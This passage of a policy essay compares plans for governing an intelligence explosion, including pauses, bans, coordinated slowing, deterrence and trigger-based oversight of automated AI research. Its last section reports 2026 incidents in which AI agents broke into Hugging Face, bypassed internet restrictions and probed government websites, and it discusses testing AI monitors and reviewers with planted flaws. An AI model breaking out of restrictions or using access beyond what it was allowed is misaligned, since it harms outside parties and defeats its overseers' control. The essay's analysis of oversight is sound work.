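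People would also have had less practice living with weaker AI. In the worst case, dangerous systems could eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could enforce the pause. PauseAI treats overhang as a danger of pauses that leave out hardware research. Governments could also limit how fast development resumes, so that companies spend the extra computing power on safety, as Gan's preferred plan requires.

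Finally, a short pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. The risk of a launch is always immediate and the benefits come later, so leaders might postpone it each time. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Enforcing a long pause could require a powerful system of control, which might push the world towards totalitarianism.

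In the simplified model with m at 2.5%, a well-used three-year pause is better than an immediate launch only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 6%. This limit is too strict, because the model counts never launching as a total failure, although people could still live good lives without superintelligence.

*Bostrom Goes Unheard* replies that getting everyone to pause would be incredibly hard, and keeping the pause going indefinitely would be just as hard. It puts the chance of preventing AGI indefinitely between 1% and 10%, if AGI isn't too difficult to build and civilisation survives the next few decades. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

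A pause is also unlikely to fail through both evasion and permanence. If rivals can easily evade it, it won't keep superintelligence away forever, and if it is strict enough to last forever, they will have few places left to evade it. The way people carry out a pause largely determines which dangers they face:

| Kind of pause | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses its lead for safety work | Needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | Too short, because leads last only months |
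| One government orders a halt | Can last longer | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Countries agree on a worldwide ban | Leaves few places to continue | Secret cheating, or a ban that never ends |
| Leading rivals suspend large training runs for a fixed period | Inspectors can check that the biggest data centres are idle | Smaller projects and algorithm research continue |

Bostrom's remaining worries are mostly political. Poorly written rules could produce paperwork instead of safety, an economic slump could make people more hostile to each other, and some campaigners could become violent. AI companies might also unite against their critics and cut off safety researchers' funding and influence. But he adds that a failed campaign could do some good, for example, if governments funded more safety research as a compromise.

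### When stopping or hurrying is right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think better management could make superintelligence safe any time soon. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats its arrival as almost certain doom and calls for a worldwide ban. In the simplified model, their view means that the launch risk (P) is near 100% and the rate at which it falls (s) is near zero. For example, if launch risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, waiting ten years raises the chance of a good outcome from 1% to only about 8%.

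They are right to want to stop if the risk is that high and nobody knows how to lower it much faster. Even in Bostrom's own now-or-never model, living people would do better without superintelligence if launch risk stayed above 97%. Someone who also counts future generations could favour stopping at a much lower risk, if humanity can have a long and good future without superintelligence.

Even this position has a place for management. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. This is a plan to speed up safety progress by changing who does the work. So their main disagreement with people who favour a short, well-managed delay is about how hard alignment is and how long it will take. Strong evidence that a safety method keeps working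 as AI becomes more capable would weaken the case for stopping.

People at the other extreme think the harm from delay outweighs everything else. At the current death rate, about 186 million people would die during a three-year wait. In the simplified model with m at 2.5%, launching immediately is best for living people if launch risk is already below about 8% and safety progress is fast, or below about 33% and safety progress is slow. If safety work achieves nothing, every year of waiting leaves them worse off, whatever the launch risk.

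This position also requires placing a high value on extra years of life. Bostrom considers the view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view, an early launch mainly threatens the young, so the best launch date is much later.

He rejects it, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value their remaining time highly, but it doesn't show that they would risk all of it for a chance of living another thousand years.

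People who worry most about delay still have a strong reason to support better management. In the 20% example, raising s from 0.3 to 1 would shorten the best wait for superintelligence by about a year and raise the chance of a good outcome from 85% to 93%.

Management deserves at least as much attention as timing if launch risk is serious but not close to certain, and if people can greatly change how fast that risk falls. The right emphasis also depends on who is planning. A president who could negotiate a halt with a rival country has good reason to work on the launch date, but a safety researcher or regulator probably can't move it and should concentrate on how well people use the time before launch.

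## Comparing the main plans

Plans for an intelligence explosion range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to an open race to build it. A planner can judge each one by asking who builds superintelligence and how fast, what stops participants from cheating, which risks the plan lowers and raises, and what must be true for it to work.

### An enforced international ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't want anyone to build superintelligence until people understand alignment far better than they do now. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the former Singularity Institute, whose researchers have written a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with four main rules:

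1. Nobody may use more than 10^24 computing operations to train a model.
2. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, must register it and let inspectors monitor it.
3. Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
4. People may go on using existing AI systems that are safe.

The treaty restricts research as well as chips because more efficient training would make small hidden clusters more dangerous, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster is not much of a threat at first. But if training efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, three years of research would make the same cluster 16 times as effective, and it could do the equivalent of those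 five years' work in less than four months.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Developers of the most advanced AI would also have to stop work until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit.

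The bill also calls for agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It has not left committee, but Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. TechRadar adds that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence. A training limit is much easier to apply, but it is based on the computing power that went into a system rather than what the system can do.

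The biggest obstacle to a ban is that the countries whose participation matters most may refuse to join. President Trump wants to win the AI race, and a ban that covered only the United States would leave other countries free to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments don't have to trust each other to sign, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the winner too. They would have governments inspect each other and, as a last resort, destroy a data centre used to break the ban.

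This reply holds only if leaders also believe the danger is very high. A president who thought the launch risk was 95% would have no reason to cheat, but one who thought it was 10%, the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, might think the gamble worthwhile. Clear evidence that alignment methods fail on stronger systems would therefore make a ban easier to agree on as well as more necessary.

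### Coordinated slowing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down together without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
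3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He expects an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

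On 30 November, Amodei added five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. The laws would also require embedded evaluators.

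The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. If a company would otherwise train a new model every three months, each making AI software three times better, a 90-day wait after each round would cut the yearly improvement from 81-fold to ninefold. The effect would be smaller in practice because older models could keep working during the wait. A company might also keep each improvement small enough to avoid the rule.

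Under the fifth principle, regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved enough to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power but proposes no figures.

OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. To pass the first limit, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

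perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p is always one-tenth, perplexity is 10, and better predictions bring perplexity closer to 1. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

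More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort to develop these tools. People can therefore support the letter while disagreeing about whether to slow down now.

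### What would stop companies from cheating

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from game theory. Each side does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one company.

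| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to resume racing. A company that cheats then expects 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Keeping the deal is worth 3, so cheating is worse if p is above one-third. If getting ahead were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to be above about 78%. Inspections that work for today's products may therefore be too weak once a lead could bring control of superintelligence.

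Critics doubt that the inspections Amodei proposes would be strong enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have begun to admit evaluators but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that companies could produce risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He objects, too, that Amodei never explains why he thinks people can build superintelligence safely.

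Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei shouldn't set the pace of the AI race because his company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei answers that self-regulation isn't enough and that the law should bind every leading company, including his own. This deals with much of Karpf's objection if legislators and regulators write the thresholds themselves. It doesn't answer the critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, who think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. They consider a slowdown useful only if it ends in a halt when safety work falls behind.

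### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain each other through threats. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept permanent domination. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A rival could escalate in steps:

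1. Spy on the project.
2. Secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data.
3. Openly attack its power supply or cooling systems with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Countries could make this less dangerous by stating in advance what they would not tolerate and building data centres far from cities. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips and powerful models away from terrorists, and strengthening a country's own chip industry and armed forces. Several states could still develop advanced AI, but only at a pace their rivals would accept.

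The analogy is imperfect because missiles are much easier to see than software progress. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI systems are answering customers or designing their successors. The early stage of an intelligence explosion can also look misleadingly slow, so a rival that waited for proof might act too late. But a rival that acted on a false alarm could start a war.

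Supporters can reply that rivals don't need proof of a bid for domination. A foreign government could recruit some of an AI company's many employees and start with secret sabotage on suspicion alone. Fear of sabotage may be enough to make a country hold back. This is plausible for the early steps, but those are also the easiest to hide or deny, so neither side would be sure where the limits were. Sabotage that corrupts training data might also leave the other country with a misaligned system instead of a weak one.

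Deterrence is better at preventing one country from dominating the others than at preventing accidents. Two countries could each hold back enough to avoid an attack and still build systems they couldn't control.

### A shared project or shared ownership

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses a precedent from satellite communications. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide satellite network. Members invested in it and voted roughly in proportion to their shares. The United States began with about 61%, which gave it the most influence, but its allies received some influence and part of the profits.

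In an Intelsat for AGI, a group of countries would fund one project, divide its income and decide together when to train or deploy a more powerful system. The members would have less reason to race each other, and no single government could easily take control. The United States might accept this more readily than an equal vote for every country, because it could keep the largest share.

But Intelsat did not end competition with the Soviet Union, which set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A similar split over AGI would restore the race that the project was supposed to prevent. A country may also prefer to keep superintelligence to itself, whereas a satellite network becomes more useful as more countries connect to it.

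Supporters can answer the second point more easily than the first. The United States needs partners because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Its allies therefore have bargaining power before superintelligence exists. A project without China could still lower the risk of a power grab inside the alliance, but it would need a separate agreement with China to avoid a race.

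In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a more modest change. Private companies would still build AGI under the laws of their own countries, but people and governments everywhere could buy shares. Foreign shareholders would gain when these companies did well, so they might have less reason to sabotage them or support rivals. Governments could adopt this plan quickly because companies, shares and stock markets already exist.

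Billions of people have almost nothing to invest, though, and a small shareholder has no real control. The host government could also seize the company once its technology became powerful enough. Bostrom argues that the likely alternatives, a company with a few very rich owners or a secret government project, would leave most people with even less. Governments could also buy shares on their citizens' behalf. But the host government could still break its promise, so shared ownership would mainly spread the income from superintelligence rather than the power over it.

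### National competition with light rules

President Trump wants the United States to win the AI race and has rejected binding limits. In September 2026 he wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). American companies therefore largely decide how fast to develop AI.

Their main commitment to the White House is the voluntary accord they signed that month. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, they have since agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee will oversee the teams and is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The government has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump instructed to keep the United States in the lead.

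In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its aims as coordinating law enforcement, preventing misuse by foreign states and criminals, and recommending laws that support innovation "without burdensome regulation". These aims focus on people who misuse AI and offer less protection against a system escaping from a law-abiding company.

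The best argument for racing is that a country gains little by slowing down alone. Suppose a country that races has a 70% chance of reaching superintelligence before its rival, and any system built in a hurry has a 30% launch risk. If the country slows down alone, its own launch risk falls to 10%, but its chance of winning falls to 40%. If both countries slow down, launch risk is 10% whoever wins, and the first country still has a 70% chance of winning. The table shows the expected value of the future, where 100% means the country wins and the launch succeeds.

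| Choice | A rival's successful launch is worth 20% | A rival's successful launch is worth 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 53% | 66% |
| Slow down alone | 44% | 70% |
| Both slow down | 68% | 85% |

With these numbers, racing is better than slowing down alone unless a rival's successful launch would be worth more than about 62% of one's own. But slowing down together is best in both columns, so the argument for racing is weaker against a deal that both sides keep than against slowing down alone.

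Supporters of competition can reply that nobody knows how to verify such a deal, and that a country whose rival cheats is back in the second row. They are right that the choice depends on verification. That is a reason to find out how well inspections could work, which a government can do without slowing down first.

### Where other governments stand

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to reach an international agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also thinks AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it, though it is highly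 uncertain about this.

Under the proposed "Manchester Compact", humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess the companies, and the public would share the benefits (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

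The compact could put international pressure on companies to accept independent checks, but governments don't plan to sign it until November 2027. If the faster estimates of AI progress are right, much of an intelligence explosion could happen before then. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact will take. Burnham needs American and Chinese approval for it, but the American government resists international regulation.

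China's position is harder to judge. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which described Amodei's first proposal as an attempt to restrict China's AI development and exclude China from governing the technology. Amodei gave grounds for that suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

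These restrictions could give American companies more time for safety work, but they also give China a reason to distrust an American offer to slow down. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could limit the damage from a mistake, but it wouldn't commit either country to slowing down.

### David Wood's Singularity Principles

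*The Singularity Principles* (Wood, 2022) is a list of 21 rules for managing disruptive technology. It doesn't name a builder or set a speed. The rules fall into four groups:

- Before starting, developers should ask whether the goal is desirable, invite outside criticism and look for unlikely but extreme outcomes.
- They should reject opaque designs and choose ones that other people can verify and audit.
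- During development, they should accept responsibility for harm, run simulations and keep humans in charge.
- Society should build agreement on the principles, turn them into law and halt projects that break them.

Principles can conflict, and listing them doesn't establish who has the authority to choose between them. For example, publishing a model's design makes it easier to audit but also easier to copy and misuse. Wood's last group of rules partly addresses this problem by calling for laws and penalties, but governments would still have to write them.

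The list is more useful as a test of other plans. OpenAI's proposed limits do badly on verification as long as outsiders can't check its perplexity figures. The White House accord includes auditors, but it is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to halt a dangerous project. Amodei's proposal does better on this point because regulators could block training runs.

### Who loses under each plan

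Smaller states have little influence under most of these plans. The United States and China would lead MIRI's treaty, and most countries are too weak to deter either of them. In an unrestricted race, smaller states would depend on the winner's generosity. A shared project offers them more, but only if its founders let them in. One person familiar with Burnham's plan told Politico that a successful compact would be a huge victory for middle powers, though these countries would still depend on others to build the technology.

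People who are dying now lose the most from a long ban. At the current death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year ban, compared with 62 million to 124 million during a delay of one or two years. Superintelligence would not have saved all of them, and a failed launch could kill everyone. An exception for narrow medical AI would reduce the loss by an unknown amount.

Future generations have the most to lose from a race, because they can't recover from extinction or a permanent dictatorship. A ban protects them from a bad launch but could hurt them if governments kept it long after superintelligence had become safe to build, or used its inspections to control their citizens. Shared ownership gives future people no direct vote, although wider ownership may make it harder for one group to impose its values on them.

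Digital minds, if they exist, could suffer under any of these plans, since none of the measures above protects them. A ban would prevent many from being created, which is a benefit only if their lives would be bad. Competition would give companies strong reasons to create as many useful systems as possible without asking whether they can suffer. A shared project could set welfare rules for all its systems, but a mistake in those rules could affect every one of them. Under almost any plan, legislators could add the limited protections that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, such as a right to leave bad conditions.

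### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who builds superintelligence, and how fast | What stops cheating | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced ban | Nobody, until it is safe | Chip tracking, inspections, and force as a last resort | AI takeover, a reckless race | Deaths during the delay, conflict over enforcement, excessive surveillance | Major powers see the danger and can detect secret projects |
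| Coordinated slowing | Leading companies, as fast as safety work allows | Embedded evaluators, audits, and regulators who can block models | AI takeover, misuse | Secret projects, control of the rules by leading companies | Safety work progresses quickly and rivals also slow down |
| Deterrence | Several states, at a pace their rivals tolerate | Spying and the threat of sabotage | Domination by one state | War, false alarms | States can see a bid for control in time |
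| Shared project | A group of countries, at a pace they agree on | Joint management and voting | Racing among members, a power grab by one of them | Too much power in one project, a rival bloc | The leading country will share control |
| Open ownership | Private companies, at a pace their governments permit | Company law and national regulation | Extreme inequality, hostility from countries left out | Seizure by the host government | Governments respect foreign shareholders' rights |
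| Competition with light rules | Private companies, as fast as they choose | Voluntary audits and existing law | A rival's victory, deaths from delay | AI takeover, a power grab by the winner | Alignment is fairly easy or companies restrain themselves |
| Singularity Principles | Anyone who follows the rules, at no set speed | Audits, and laws that governments have yet to write | Careless development | False confidence in vague rules | Governments turn principles into enforceable law |

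No plan is best in every row. A ban is the best choice if launch risk is close to certain and people can't reduce it soon. Competition is easiest to defend if alignment is easy and a rival's victory would be a disaster. Coordinated slowing suits the large range of cases in between, if rivals can check each other. Governments could later turn a slowdown into a ban if safety work stalled, or, if it went well, relax the limits or invite more countries into a shared project.

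### What most plans have in common

Some measures would be worth having even if a planner later changed to a different plan:

1. Track AI chips and large data centres. Inspectors need this information for a ban or a slowdown. Countries that rely on deterrence need to know what their rivals are building, and a country that races can use the same records to catch smugglers.
2. Let independent evaluators into AI companies. Amodei's plan, the Manchester Compact and the White House accord all provide for outside checks, although the evaluators' access and powers differ. Under a ban, people with this experience would know what a secret project looked like.
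3. Protect powerful models from theft. A thief could use a stolen model to break a ban, ignore a slowdown or catch up in a race.
4. Report serious incidents and keep hotlines open between rival governments. These help people learn from accidents and make it less likely that one country mistakes another's accident for an attack.
5. Pay for research on alignment and monitoring. Someone who wants to launch early needs it soon, and supporters of a ban need it before they can ever lift the ban.
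6. Give a regulator the staff and legal authority to stop a dangerous training run. Even a government that prefers light rules may need this power in an emergency.

These measures have drawbacks. Inspectors could leak secrets, a government could use emergency powers to take over a company, and deterrence weakens if data centres are too well protected to sabotage. Courts and legislatures can limit the first two dangers by deciding beforehand what inspectors may see and when emergency powers expire. The third is a conflict between plans, but guarding models against theft is less likely to weaken deterrence than protecting data centres from every attack.

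Several of the measures are also cheap. Amodei suggests that the American government's AI testing agency could set the capability thresholds in his plan. The Associated Press puts the agency's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more a year, and the extra staff would be useful whether the government later chose to race, slow down or stop.

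## Setting warning signs and responses in advance

Outside evaluators and regulators with the power to stop a training run are useful only if someone decides in time to use that power. People can make that decision beforehand by setting triggers, which tie a warning sign to an agreed response.

Ordinary lawmaking may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). During the wait, the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost nothing to 26%. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a wait of the same length would span about ten years of progress at the earlier pace. Legislators can avoid the delay by passing emergency powers in advance, to be used only if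 an agreed warning sign appears. Agreeing on the sign early also makes it harder for a company or president who is ahead in the race to dismiss it.

### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see what happens inside AI companies, steer and constrain it, and adapt to its effects.

Visibility comes first because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and auditors on three subjects:

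- How likely an explosion is. Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, which would improve the estimates of r.
- Whether one has begun. The reports would include the share of research contributions that come from AI and the speed at which algorithms are improving.
- How well people oversee the work. Companies would explain who approves wider internal use of a new system, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and what has gone wrong.

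Governments could also place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

To constrain an explosion, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or let development continue only if a company monitors its automated research properly. They could work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else. They could require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. To steer AI towards safety research or neglected diseases, they could offer prizes, tax incentives and computing power. Rival countries could share incident reports, rehearse an explosion in war games and make clear whether they would try to stop each other from scaling up automated research.

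Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow down every company except its favourite. A published trigger that applies equally to all companies would make this harder.

The third priority, adaptation, includes emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. It also includes medical defences against engineered diseases, AI tools that help courts and legislatures check the executive, and AI that citizens can use to detect unlawful government uses of the technology. Triggers suit only responses that can start quickly. Many of these safeguards take years to build, so governments have to start on them now.

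Chan and colleagues don't propose any thresholds, and they say in a note that a precise definition of an intelligence explosion is left for future work. Planners therefore have to set their own thresholds.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has five parts:

1. An indicator that people can measure repeatedly in the same way.
2. A threshold, chosen before the measurement, with a rule for uncertain results.
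3. A verifier who doesn't work for the company and can examine its unreleased models.
4. A response with a deadline and a named person who can order it.
5. An expiry rule that sets out what evidence ends the response and what happens if that evidence never arrives.

Naming the person who will respond to a warning sign can make a large difference. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a misbehaving agent after a person began reviewing it. An engineer with standing authority to stop any suspicious run might have stopped it much sooner.

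### A trigger for automated AI research

The following example uses two indicators. The first is the share of research that AI leads, with only high-level human supervision. The second is the pace of progress compared with a fixed period in the past.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the second. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. On Anthropic's benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

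Either indicator could be high without an intelligence explosion. Delegating research to AI doesn't always make it faster, and progress might speed up because the company bought more chips. If both are high, AI is more likely to be driving the acceleration.

The planner also has to decide whether to act on one high reading or wait for two. Suppose there are two indicators, each with a 20% chance of missing a real explosion and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. A trigger that requires only one high reading misses 4% of explosions but raises a false alarm 19% of the time. Requiring both cuts false alarms to 1% but misses 36% of explosions. So it makes sense to require one high reading for a minor response and two for a major one. The table gives an example with illustrative thresholds.

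| | Early warning | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI leads 25% of research, or progress is 1.5 times as fast as in the baseline period | AI leads 50% of research, and progress is twice as fast in two quarterly readings in a row |
| Verifier | An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models | The same evaluator, who also gives the regulator the full evidence |
| Response | Within two weeks, the company starts monthly reports, lists the decisions that only people may make, and tests its human reviewers | Within three days, the regulator bars the newest models from helping to build their successors, except for safety research |
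| Expiry | Both indicators stay below their thresholds for two quarters | Reviewers catch 95% of planted flaws and can stop a run within 15 minutes; otherwise after 180 days, unless the regulator publishes reasons to renew |

Anthropic's figures of 26% in August and 1.9 in October would have set off the early warning but not the full trigger.

The idea of planting flaws comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who suggest hiding them in AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airports use a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto security officers' X-ray screens. Apollo Research has tested the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Reviewers may perform worse in real work than in tests, because they can be unusually alert when they suspect a test.

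The full trigger would probably fire late. Suppose the evaluator measures progress over the previous 12 months and the pace suddenly doubles. After six months, half of the measurement still covers the old pace, so the reading is only 1.5 times the old pace. It reaches 2 after a year, and the second quarterly reading at that level comes three months later. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old pace. A six-month measurement would react twice as fast but vary more by chance. The early warning partly solves this problem because it would fire after six months.

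### How the measurements can mislead

Reports from a company's own staff can be far off. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

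The share of research led by AI has a similar weakness because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledges in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs* (September 2026).

Outsiders who dismiss a company's claims can also be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

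Definitions can change the result just as much. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-times speed-up, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. METR also warned that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

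A threshold can also count either all acceleration or only the part AI causes. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple calculation, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the baseline, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the baseline. At that share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the baseline before AI alone had doubled it. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

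Some measures become less informative as they near their maximum. AI already writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so that share can barely rise even if AI contributes much more. Comparing the amounts of work done by AI and humans is not much more informative, because AI can produce enormous quantities of text. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person thousands of years to read.

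A company-wide average can hide projects in which AI leads all the work. Suppose a company has 20 equally large research projects. AI could lead a quarter of the work in each, or all the work in five and none in the rest. The company would report an average of 25% either way, but in the second case five projects could already be running without close human direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

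### How companies and governments responded in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It then started containing them, nine days after the attack began.

OpenAI decided on the further response itself. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. The pause applied to its latest models and to training meant to prepare them for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, it said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

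The September incident shows some improvement, since OpenAI stopped the run within three hours. The agent had bypassed internet restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had also paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press tied it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

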